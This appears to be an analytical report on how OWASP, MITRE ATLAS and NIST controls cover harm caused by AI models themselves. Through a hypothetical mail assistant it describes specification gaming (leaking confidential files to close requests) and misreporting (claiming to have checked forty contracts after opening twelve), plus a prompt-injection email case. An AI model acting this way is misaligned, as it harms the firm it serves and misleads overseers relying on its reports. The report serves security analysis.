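# How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST security controls treat risks that come from the AI model itself

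## What security frameworks protect, and what counts as misbehaviour by the model

Security frameworks for artificial intelligence are public documents that set out what can go wrong with an AI system and what an organisation should do about it. Security teams use three families of them: OWASP's Top 10 lists, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and NIST's catalogue of safeguards, which NIST is now adapting to AI. People who defend computers against intruders wrote all three, and the typical entry describes an attack. But a language model can also do damage without an attacker. It can state falsehoods, delete the wrong records, or work towards something its developers never wanted. Model-originated risk is the risk of harm from what the model itself says or does, whether or not an attacker is involved. Some framework entries cover part of this risk. Whether the frameworks also cover a model with the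 wrong aims, or treat the model only as a target, depends on the wording of individual entries and on a few underlying definitions.

### Three bodies and what they publish

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that became known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. It now also ranks the risks to applications that use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of this list in August 2026, the third according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Hundreds of security experts contributed to it, drawing on thousands of recorded incidents. The guide explains each risk, describes attack scenarios and gives remedies. A second OWASP list covers agents, which are AI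 systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human supervision. One entry on that list is rogue agents, which stray from the job their owners gave them.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE describes it as a living knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission). *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, explains that a tactic is an attacker's goal and a technique is a method of reaching it. The catalogue is growing quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques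 and more than 20 new case studies from one phase of work with industry. They cover agents because such systems act with less human oversight, "creating new opportunities for adversaries". They put adversaries first, but add that agents also bring new risks to an organisation generally.

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes security standards for the federal government. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which everyone calls SP 800-53, runs to nearly 500 pages of safeguards. For AI, NIST is preparing overlays. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls that somebody has selected and adapted for one kind of system or use, so that an organisation need not start from the whole catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes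 five of them, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (The odd name dates from October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

The format of each document partly determines which risks it can cover. OWASP can rank any risk it considers serious enough. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so it has no obvious place for an event without an adversary. It is harder to tell in advance what SP 800-53 covers, because its safeguards may work against causes that nobody had in mind when writing them.

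### What the basic terms let in

Information security protects three properties. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation that takes its wording from NIST, roughly defines them as confidentiality, meaning that only people with permission can see information; integrity, meaning that nobody improperly changes or destroys it; and availability, meaning that people can reliably get it when they need it. NIST's *security control* entry defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects those properties. Examples include keeping a log and least privilege, which means limiting a program to the access it needs for its task.

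NIST defines threats broadly enough to include floods and employees' mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Its *threat* entry collects about twenty definitions from the agency's publications, and most begin with "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, its assets or other people. NIST defines a *vulnerability* just as broadly, as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and its *threat source* definition includes a situation that may "accidentally trigger" the weakness. SP 800-53 lists human errors, natural disasters and structural failures alongside hostile attacks.

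So nothing in NIST's core vocabulary demands an attacker. The limit lies at the other end of the definition. In the version that SP 800-53 uses, the harm has to arrive through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. A model that leaks a file fits easily. A model that gives a patient bad advice, in a conversation that everyone authorised, fits only if one stretches the words, because no one has altered or disclosed any record. (A few NIST publications use a shorter definition without the list of routes, and that one would let the bad advice in.)

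The term "attack surface", by contrast, only applies if there is an attacker. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. An analyst who starts by mapping an AI system's attack surface will therefore produce a good map of the ways in, but the map will leave out the model's own tendencies because they are already inside the system.

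### Three ways to lose the same file

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 LLM list, gives an example that illustrates most of the distinctions needed here. A personal assistant has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When the model reads the email to summarise it, the instructions make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model follow instructions its operator did not intend.

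The same mailbox plugin can expose a confidential contract without an attacker. A user asks the assistant to send the contract to Anna in the legal department, and the model sends it to another Anna, who works for a supplier. This is an error, because the model was working on the right task but did it badly. OWASP doesn't give this example, but it recognises the cause. It names two common triggers for excessive agency, prompt injection and hallucination. In hallucination, a model produces false content because the prompt was poor or the model is weak.

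OWASP's entry does not include the third version. Suppose that the developer trained the assistant by rewarding it whenever a correspondent marked a request as resolved. A client asks to see the contract. Asking the owner for permission would leave the request open for days, while attaching the file closes it at once, so the assistant attaches the file. It had the right address and had read the word "confidential" correctly. The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim, or follows a learned tendency, that differs from what its developers or users intend. This form of misalignment is called specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Nobody hijacked, poisoned or tampered with the model, so it is an "uncompromised model", a term that NIST also uses.

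The three events look almost alike from outside. Each is a breach of confidentiality in which a file was emailed out, and each adds one line to the mail server's log. But preventing a repeat requires a different fix for each cause. After the attack, it makes sense to screen incoming mail for hidden instructions. After the mix-up over Anna, a better model or a prompt to confirm the address would help. Neither fix does much about the assistant that sent the file to get a request closed. There was no hidden instruction to catch, and a more capable model with the same training might find more requests that it can close this way. Someone would have to notice the tendency and then change the training.

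For the original story, OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a login that grants only reading rights, or a rule that the user must review each message and press "send". The first two stop all three versions, because they block sending regardless of why the model attempts it. This is the best argument for leaving misalignment to ordinary security practice, and it is a good one. It is weaker when the assistant's job includes sending mail, because the product then needs that permission to work.

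The causes can overlap. A model may guess at an address because its training rewarded confident guesses, so the result is both an error and a learned tendency. An attacker who poisons the training data may produce a model with bad aims of its own. Checking whether the failures are scattered or consistently lean in one direction, and whether more skill would make them rarer, can help separate error from misalignment, though it won't settle every case.

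Guidance for practitioners tends to count only two causes of misbehaviour by the model, mistakes and manipulation. In announcing its new list, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, on the need to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns of an assistant that "is tricked or makes a mistake". Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to phone app developers, illustrates the OWASP risk with an attacker who commands the model to delete files and a model tricked into sending data out. "Fail" could cover a misaligned model, but a reader who interprets it that way will probably still look for mistakes rather than misalignment.

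The word "misaligned" can mislead, because NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI uses it for outputs that an outside attacker causes. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the taxonomy's item "Misaligned Outputs" describes the same attack as another item, indirect prompt injection, but in terms of the attacker's objective.

### Four questions for every entry

This report uses four questions of its own to determine what an entry actually covers. OWASP, MITRE and NIST have not adopted them.

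1. Can the entry apply when there is no attacker?
2. Does it name a cause inside the model, such as its training or its goals?
3. Does it call for behavioural evaluation?
4. Does its control still work if the model does not cooperate with it?

An entry can cover harm without an attacker and still have little to do with misalignment, since a mistake such as picking the wrong Anna is enough to qualify. The second question therefore asks about causes. "The plugin had too many permissions" is true in all three versions of the email story, but it describes the plugin. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found the same divide in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* when they matched the 2025 OWASP list against MITRE's dictionary of software weaknesses. They found ready equivalents for excessive agency, namely missing checks on who may do what, but none for misinformation, which they attribute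 to how the model generates text and not to a flaw in the software around it.

Behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do, rather than whether others can break into it. A penetration tester would send the email assistant a message with hidden instructions and see whether it follows them. An evaluator would give the assistant a few thousand ordinary mailboxes, each with a confidential file and a client who wants it, and count how often the assistant sends the file. An assistant could resist the hidden instructions every time and still send the file in many of the ordinary mailboxes.

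Cooperation is the least familiar of the four ideas because traditional controls such as firewalls do not depend on it. Some AI controls do. An instruction not to forward confidential files works only if the model follows it, whereas a read-only login works regardless. A rule that a human must approve each message falls between the two. It holds if the user sees the actual message and its attachment, but if the user sees a summary written by the model ("reply to client, documents attached"), the check is only as reliable as that summary.

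Kiribuchi and colleagues treat AI security as the part of AI safety that protects systems from malicious actions. On that definition, a model with bad aims falls outside security, and a security framework can reasonably leave it out. This reasoning suits ATLAS quite well, but it suits NIST and OWASP less well because both already cover risks that don't require an attacker. NIST's definitions include accidents of every kind, and OWASP's list of security risks includes misinformation. Their omission of models with bad aims therefore needs a different justification.

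### Why a missing entry has consequences

NIST states that the controls in SP 800-53 are mandatory for US federal information systems, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. The requirement does not cover national security systems, and private companies may use the catalogue as they choose. An agency sorts its systems by how much harm a failure would do, selects controls, puts them in place, and checks that they work before authorising the system to operate. Nearly everything after the selection step depends on which controls were selected. According to a draft outline from NIST (2026), selection for the AI overlays begins by mapping NIST's taxonomy of attacks to controls, so a risk that is not an attack has no natural place in the process.

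OWASP also maps its entries to the NIST and MITRE documents and now publishes a crosswalk to other compliance frameworks, so an omission in one list can be repeated in others. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". By the same reasoning, teams that rely on a shared vocabulary may overlook the risks it leaves out.

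An organisation can add its own tests, and a careful one will. But an assessor with a short deadline for approving the email assistant might confirm only that the logs work, that the access rights match the job, and that the model ignores hidden instructions in a dozen test messages. The assessor could then approve the assistant without testing how it handles an ordinary request for the contract from an ordinary client, because the form doesn't require that test.

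## Excessive agency in the OWASP list for LLM applications

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act once a developer connects it to other software through extensions, which vendors also call tools, skills or plugins. OWASP calls this ability agency. If the model's output names a function and fills in the details (send a message to Anna with this file attached), the surrounding software runs that function. An agent repeats this step many times, and the result of each action goes back to the model to guide the next one.

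OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions "in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs from an LLM", whatever made the model malfunction. "Manipulated" implies an attacker, but an output can be unexpected or ambiguous without one. The vulnerability lies in the application's ability to turn a bad output into a damaging action, not in the output itself. OWASP distinguishes this from improper output handling, in which an application passes on the model's text without enough checking, so that a web page might run code that the model wrote.

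### Three root causes

OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and one application can have all of these faults.

Functionality is what a tool can do. It is excessive when, for example, a developer wants a model to read documents from a company's archive but picks a ready-made extension that can also edit and delete them. It is also excessive when a team forgets to disconnect a plugin that it tried during development and later replaced.

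A tool has the permissions of the account it uses. Suppose a shopping assistant looks up products in a database through an account that can also change and delete records. If the tool passes on queries that the model writes, one wrong query can wipe the table, even if the tool has no delete function. In another of OWASP's examples, an extension that should read one user's files logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

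Autonomy is excessive when the application carries out a high-impact action that nothing outside the model has verified. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The application should ask first even if the user wants an assistant that can delete documents and the account has only the permissions it needs.

An auditor could find all of these faults by reading the application's code and settings, without running the model once.

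### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency rose from eighth in the 2023 edition to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the August 2026 edition, though the wording of its entry changed less than its rank.

| Edition | Entry | Outputs that can lead to harm | Usual word for the add-ons | Actions a human should approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM08 | unexpected or ambiguous | plugins | all |
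| 2025 | LLM06 | unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated | extensions | high-impact ones |
| 2026 | LLM03 | unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated | tools | high-impact ones |

The original 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM08*, already had the same three root causes. It listed the possible reasons for a malfunction in a single bracket, from hallucination and prompt injection to "just a poorly-performing model". For 2025, OWASP sorted these into faults and attacks, and added a compromised fellow agent to the attacks. It also added the word "manipulated" to the definition. In the 2023 mailbox scenario, the hidden instructions only made the assistant send spam from the user's account, whereas in the 2025 version they make it steal sensitive information. These edits put slightly more emphasis on attacks, though OWASP kept the clause that covers any cause of malfunction.

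The change to human approval matters more in practice. OWASP narrowed its advice from approving all actions to approving high-impact ones, presumably because a person can't sensibly confirm every step of an agent that makes dozens of calls per task. But someone now has to decide in advance which actions are high-impact.

According to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing and monitoring software for AI applications, OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design, a separate entry in 2023, and divided its concerns between two other entries. Excessive agency covers what a tool may do, and supply chain covers where the tool came from.

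Excessive agency rose to third place after LLM products changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that most LLM applications in 2024 were chat windows or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and the ability to work through several steps on their own had become normal. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the expert votes for the 2026 ranking and the incident records that OWASP consulted both indicated that the damage is happening with agents.

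The substance of the entry stayed much the same in the new edition. The definition and root causes that Infosecurity Magazine reports from it match the 2025 version almost word for word. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) found that the remedies "did not change much", although the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122. According to Respan, the new edition is firmer about where safeguards belong. Passwords and the power to make changes should sit in trusted code outside the model, and a policy engine with fixed rules should recheck each privileged request at execution. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that the entry now also refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications when the model is an actor and not just a component.

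### One mailbox, eight remedies

OWASP lists eight remedies in the 2025 entry. A less secure version of its mail assistant example shows what each one achieves. This assistant's only job is to summarise one employee's incoming mail, but its mail plugin can also send and delete messages. A second tool fetches web pages, and a third runs any command on the company's server. The assistant logs in with a company account that can access every mailbox, and it acts without human approval.

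The employee's mailbox contains the confidential contract from the earlier example. The assistant could send it out because of a hidden instruction, a mix-up over Anna or a learned habit of closing requests. Nothing in the application would stop the assistant from sending it in any of these cases.

The simplest remedy is to remove tools. A program that summarises mail doesn't need to fetch web pages, so the developer disconnects that tool. This closes a less obvious leak, because text can leave the company inside the web address that a model requests, but the assistant can still email the contract. The developer needs to know which tools the task requires, but not why the model might misuse the others.

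Next the developer replaces the mail plugin with one that can only read mail. If the model now produces an order to send the contract, nothing happens, again regardless of what caused the order, because the plugin can't send mail.

The assistant still has the command tool, though, and a single command can send an email. OWASP therefore warns separately against open-ended tools. If the assistant needs to save its summaries, the developer can write a small tool that only saves files. This advice assumes that nobody can list in advance everything a model might do with an open-ended tool, which is at least as true of a misaligned model as of an attacked one.

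Cutting permissions enforces the limit at the mail server. The assistant logs in through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access, and the grant covers only reading. The server therefore rejects any attempt to send mail, whichever plugin makes it. This seems redundant while the read-only plugin is in place, but it still blocks sending if a colleague later reinstalls the old plugin. This remedy also doesn't depend on any theory of the model's behaviour.

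OWASP also advises running each tool with the permissions of the person it is working for. The developer therefore replaces the company account with the employee's own login, so the tool can't read anyone else's mail. This only prevents harm that requires going beyond the employee's permissions. It doesn't protect the contract, because the employee is allowed to open and send it.

Human approval depends on the user noticing what is wrong with a message. With read-only access there is nothing to approve, so suppose the developer had kept the sending function and made the user press "send" on every message. The contract would then go out only if the user allowed it. A contract addressed to a stranger probably looks wrong, but one addressed to the other Anna looks nearly right, and a polite reply that gives a client what the client asked for looks like good work. OWASP puts the approval step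 in the tool or in the system behind it so that the model can't skip it, but the software can't make the user read carefully.

Under "complete mediation", OWASP says that the system carrying out an action should check every request against a policy, "rather than relying on an LLM to decide if an action is allowed". If the assistant can still send email, the mail server could refuse any outgoing message with a confidential file attached. That would stop the contract from being sent in all three cases. Developers can apply this remedy without knowing why the model's judgement might be unreliable, but it works only if somebody has written the right rule.

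The eighth remedy is to sanitise the model's inputs and outputs, with most emphasis on the inputs. A filter might remove the hidden instruction before the model reads the email. This advice implies that the cause of the problem is text from outside. Input filtering has no effect on the mix-up between the two Annas or on a habit the model learned in training.

OWASP also lists logging and rate limits, but says they only reduce the damage. A limit on outgoing mail would slow an attacker trying to steal the whole inbox, but it wouldn't prevent the contract from being leaked in a single message.

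Together, OWASP's mitigations for excessive agency protect against a misaligned model better than one might expect from a list written with attackers in mind, because only the input filter depends on hostile text being present.

### When the job requires the permission

Suppose the employer now wants the assistant to answer clients' routine requests, including those for copies of their contracts. The assistant has to send mail and attach files, so the read-only plugin and login are no longer enough. Citadelo explains excessive agency as an agent being able to do more than its job needs. That explanation doesn't cover this assistant, which can do only what its job needs.

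The developer could still restrict the sending tool to addresses on the firm's contact list. That would keep strangers from receiving anything, but not the wrong Anna, who works for a supplier and is on the list. A ban on sending confidential files is no longer practical, because the firm marks all its contracts confidential and clients are entitled to their own. A better rule would have the mail server look up who signed each contract and release it only to them, so the supplier's Anna would get nothing.

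One client asks for the latest copy of a contract up for renewal. The client is a party to it, so the rule allows the message. But the owner has noted on the last page of this copy how far the firm would drop its price. The assistant has read the notes. It could ask the owner, which would leave the request open until tomorrow, or attach the file and close the request now. Its training rewarded closed requests, so it attaches the file.

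The assistant sent a permitted type of document to a permitted recipient, using a tool it needs and the right account. Nobody tricked it into doing this, but the firm still lost its negotiating position. Removing any of these permissions would have prevented the loss, but also the hundreds of replies that the firm was happy with.

A defender of OWASP's entry could reasonably answer that the assistant had too much autonomy, because sending that file was a high-impact action and no one approved it. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a column in which Steve Wilson, the founder of the list, sets an even stricter test by calling for human approval of anything that is hard to reverse. No one can take back an email that a client has read, so on that test every reply needs approval.

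Asking the owner to approve every reply would work if the owner read each attachment to the last page, but the owner may stop doing so after thirty harmless contracts in a morning. The firm would also lose much of the time it bought the assistant to save. If the assistant asks for approval only when the stakes are high, somebody has to decide beforehand which replies those are, and a contract going to its own signatory would hardly stand out. The developer needed to recognize that the autonomy was excessive before the notes went out, when this was harder to see.

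Adding more rules has a similar weakness, because each rule blocks a particular way of closing a request and the assistant's training still favours whichever remaining way is fastest. If the firm required approval for every attached contract, the assistant might instead copy the relevant page into the body of its reply. The firm could write a rule against that too, but probably only after it had happened.

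A behavioural evaluation before launch could have shown the developer how often the assistant closed such requests without asking.

### Where the entry puts the fault

The entry can apply without an attacker, because OWASP's definition includes every cause of malfunction. The illustrations are narrower. The worked scenario in the 2023 and 2025 editions is a prompt injection. For 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a new diagram that arranges the ten risks by their role in an attack, with ways in on the outside, amplifiers in the middle ring and the final impact at the centre. Excessive agency is among the amplifiers, but it has a dashed outline because it can also be a way in, for instance through a compromised tool. The diagram has no starting point for a case where an assistant sends out the owner's notes unprompted.

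The project's leaders use similar language in their general advice. Help Net Security quotes them as wanting developers to build systems in which, "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Following this advice will also limit the damage from a model that causes harm without being fooled, but the advice gives developers no reason to look for such a model.

The entry hardly names a cause inside the model. The closest it comes is the phrase about a poorly performing model, which OWASP lists as a trigger, not as a root cause. The root causes are all things that the deployer granted. Constantin's summary is that excessive agency is about what someone has handed the model, not what the model says. The word "malfunction" also fits misalignment badly. The request-closing assistant did what its training had rewarded, and in that sense it was working. The definition still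 covers the harm, because the firm did not expect the assistant's output. But a reader who then looks up the root causes will check the assistant's tools and logins and find nothing wrong with them.

It makes practical sense for OWASP to put first what developers control, because most people who use the list build applications on a model that another company trained. They can disconnect a tool quickly, but they can't retrain the model. Their limited control is a weaker reason for leaving out the model's tendencies altogether, because they still choose which model to use and can test it before giving it access to a mailbox.

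OWASP does not ask for such a test in the 2025 entry, so the answer to the third question, on behavioural evaluation, is no. The testing tools it recommends in that entry look for flaws in the application's software. Logging might reveal a tendency, but only after the assistant has acted on it. Citadelo and Respan list no behavioural tests among the 2026 remedies either. OWASP publishes a separate AI Testing Guide, which according to Respan covers reliability and fairness as well as resistance to attack, but a developer could follow the excessive agency entry without doing any of that testing.

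The entry does best on the fourth question, because most of its controls still work if the model does not cooperate. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, explained to ReversingLabs that no one can guarantee a model won't be fooled, because accepting untrusted input is part of what it does. But permissions limit what a fooled model can do, and they can follow fixed rules even though the model does not. An agent that can reach one record instead of the whole database can do correspondingly less harm. Hayes was talking about fooled agents, but the point about permissions applies equally to misaligned ones.

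Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the whole approach. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing," Maccherone told ReversingLabs. An agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so on this view no one can approve that behaviour in advance, and adding more gates won't make the agent secure. Maccherone would prefer a system that detects failures quickly, works out their causes and adapts so that they don't recur. The attention to causes is an advantage over OWASP's entry, since it would lead someone to ask why the assistant keeps sending out files that it should have asked about. The case for more agency is less convincing, because it depends on the agent being pointed at the right thing, and nobody has yet established that for a possibly misaligned model.

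## Misinformation in the OWASP list, and the incident data behind its rank

Even a model without tools can do damage by making a false statement that someone believes. OWASP has had an entry for this risk since 2023 and has changed how it describes the problem in each edition. It first blamed the people who trusted the model, then the model's output. In 2026 it extended the entry to software that acts on the output without anyone reading it.

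### From trusting users to automated actions

The Misinformation entry was first called Overreliance. In a draft of the first list, OWASP (2023) warned that relying on LLMs without proper oversight could lead to misinformation, legal trouble and a damaged reputation. An early release, preserved in an online copy of *LLM09*, defined overreliance as people or systems depending on a model "without sufficient oversight". The official page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM09*, starts instead with a model that states something false with authority (a hallucination or, in NIST's preferred term, a confabulation). Harm follows when people or systems trust the statement without checking it. In one of the page's scenarios, developers accept insecure code that a model suggested.

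Researchers use "overreliance" in much the same way. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, defines it as users accepting incorrect AI outputs. The review adds that policymakers want humans to oversee AI, which makes users the last defence against its failures, but users who rely on it too much are bad at noticing them.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry Misinformation and reduced overreliance to a related issue that makes the harm worse. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible. The 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, adds incomplete and unsupported information. It also covers output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a human decision.

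The bigger change is the wider audience, which now includes programs as well as people. Suppose that the mail assistant from the earlier examples reads a contract that expires in January and passes "June" to the program that schedules renewals. The program accepts any valid date, so the firm misses the renewal even though no person read the wrong date and believed it. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, explains that a person might have double-checked the answer, but an automated workflow has no reviewer. Help Net Security quotes the project leads, who call misinformation "a system-level failure" for this reason. Invicti gives a milder example, in which a coding assistant files an urgent ticket about a security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

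OWASP's diagram of the ten risks doesn't fit this well. According to *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the Swiss security site DCOD, the diagram puts misinformation at the centre with data theft and runaway resource use, as one of the final impacts of an attack. In the renewal-date case, the false output came before the damage. The new material also overlaps with OWASP's separate list for agents, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists.

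### Causes and remedies in the official text

In its 2025 entry, OWASP names hallucination as a major cause of misinformation. The model fills gaps in its training data with statistically likely text, so an invented answer can sound as good as a correct one. The other causes it gives are biased training data and incomplete information. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine lists hallucination, biased data and ambiguous prompts. OWASP gives causes inside the model here, which it hardly does for excessive agency, but they only explain why a model might lack the right answer, not why it might have the right answer and give a different one.

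OWASP illustrates the 2025 entry with real cases. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers, and the airline lost a lawsuit over it. ChatGPT invented legal precedents that ended up in court. Health chatbots suggested that experts were still debating treatments that had no support. Coding assistants recommended software libraries that were insecure or didn't exist.

The entry also includes a scenario in which OWASP is unusually explicit that no malicious attacker was needed. A company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. OWASP still lists the scenario under "Example Attack Scenarios", the standard heading in its template.

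The first of OWASP's eight remedies is retrieval-augmented generation. The application searches a trusted database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from a document instead of from its training alone. Developers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), add automatic checks on important outputs, and adopt coding practices that catch bad suggestions. The other four remedies concern people and still address overreliance, despite the entry's new name. They are reviewers who compare answers with outside sources, warnings about the model's limits, an interface that labels AI-generated content, and training for users.

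OWASP's 2023 entry told developers to monitor outputs regularly, give a model the same prompt several times and compare the answers. OWASP dropped this useful advice, the closest the entry came to behavioural evaluation, from the 2025 version. The 2025 text implies that someone should have measured the medical chatbot's accuracy before launch, but none of its eight remedies is a test of how the model tends to behave.

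The 2026 edition also has remedies for automated actions, and Citadelo names two. "Ground Claims Before Action" requires an output to rest on authoritative and current sources before anything acts on it. The "Claim-Check-Act Pattern" puts a check between producing a claim and acting on it. In the renewal example, the scheduling program would accept a date only after a separate check had found the same date in the contract, which would have caught the June error.

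### How the incident data changed the ranking

Practitioners voted on the earlier lists, and nobody tested their judgement against actual incidents. For 2026 the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read and sort the records, which found enough detail in 6,639. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to "really weigh into the decision making". The project gave the vote about 75% of the weight and the incident data about 25%, because its leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the practitioners' judgement.

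| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Vote compared with incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | first in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | full agreement |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | both supported the rise |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | practitioners' concern drove the rise |
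| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | near the bottom in the vote, near the top by incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | |

ReversingLabs writes that misinformation moved up to sixth place and unbounded consumption to seventh, which reverses their correct order. SC Media, Invicti and Respan list the entries in the order shown here.

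Misinformation had the widest gap between vote and incident data of any entry on the OWASP list. Its rise from ninth to seventh between editions probably understates the effect of the incident data, because Respan reports that the data moved the entry several places above where the 2026 vote alone would have put it.

The published order suggests that OWASP probably did not average the two rankings with three parts vote to one part data. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Vote and data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, and if both put it second, its average of 2 would have placed it first, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may instead have combined vote totals with incident counts, in which case a large enough majority could have kept prompt injection on top, or it may have used another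 rule. ReversingLabs reports the weights, and that a quarter-weight can move an entry by a tier, but gives no formula, so readers cannot work out misinformation's exact position in the vote or the data from its seventh place in the list.

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams fight these attacks so hard that few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims didn't notice the hidden instructions, or if whoever recorded a stolen mailbox filed it under information disclosure. HackerDNA notes that OWASP's guidance on prompt injection begins by admitting that no reliable prevention exists. Imperfect defences could still stop most attempts, so the admission doesn't contradict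 OWASP's explanation, but it is a reason to be a little more cautious about crediting the low count to good defence.

### What gets into an incident database

Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data reflects what has caused harm. That is broadly right, but the data includes only harm that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and reported.

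The two kinds of database also collect different events. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products so that makers can fix them and customers can update. The firm that missed its renewal would probably have nothing to report there, because a model getting a date wrong isn't a flaw that a software update can fix. A database of AI harms is much more likely to include such a case. Most of the misinformation incidents therefore probably came from the harm database, and a collection built only from vulnerability databases might have contained very few of them. The entry's rank may depend a good deal on how many records each source supplied.

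Reporting is uneven within misinformation as well. When a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the opposing side has a reason to look it up, and the mistake makes the news. A firm that gets a wrong renewal date from a model might blame a colleague and never find out what happened. This suggests that the incident data misses many cases. But people ask models so many questions that even a rare kind of error can produce a long list of incidents, and the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how often people used the systems.

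Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an analysis from a company that sells code-checking software, goes further, arguing that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, whereas the most expensive failures in the incident data had no attacker. That habit is a good explanation of the vote, but the claim about expense goes too far, because the ranking relied on how often failures occurred and OWASP has not reported their total cost. Misinformation incidents can also involve an attacker, as in one of OWASP's 2023 scenarios, where a malicious actor feeds false information to a news organisation's model.

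The results also depend on how the classifiers treated incidents without an attacker. They sorted records into ten risk categories, none of which depends on whether an attacker was present. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database because it wrongly concludes that the database is a test copy. The false conclusion is misinformation and the deletion is excessive agency. Consistently assigning such cases to one of these categories would raise that entry, but ReversingLabs describes no rule for choosing. The 1,075 records without enough detail, about 14% of the total, could also have changed the results if they were mostly of one kind.

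OWASP also moved some risks from one entry to another. The 2025 list gave two of them as examples of misinformation. Attackers registering package names that models invent is now a supply chain risk, and insecure code from assistants now falls under improper output handling. The misinformation entry therefore had a slightly different scope when it ranked ninth than it does now at seventh.

The incident data still supports OWASP's decision to move misinformation up, since even a patchy collection of thousands of records is better evidence of past harm than a vote. It provides much less evidence about misalignment, because a false statement counts as misinformation whether the model lacked the correct facts or had access to them.

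### A wrong answer and a false report

A client asks how much notice it must give to end its contract, and the mail assistant answers thirty days. That was correct until the parties signed an amendment last spring, but nobody added the amendment to the archive, so the assistant could not detect the error.

The same week, the owner asks the assistant to go through forty contracts and list those that renew automatically. The assistant opens twelve, finds three that do, and reports that it checked all forty and found three. This is misreporting, meaning that the output misstates what the model did or found. The assistant had the information to report accurately, because its working context contained only the twelve files it had opened.

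Misreporting doesn't prove misalignment. In a long task, the model may have lost track of its progress, in which case the report is another error. But training could also cause misreporting. If the developer rewarded reports that looked complete without checking them against the work, the model would have learned that reporting "all forty" gets a higher reward than reporting "twelve so far". This is called specification gaming, and it may get worse as models learn to write more convincing reports.

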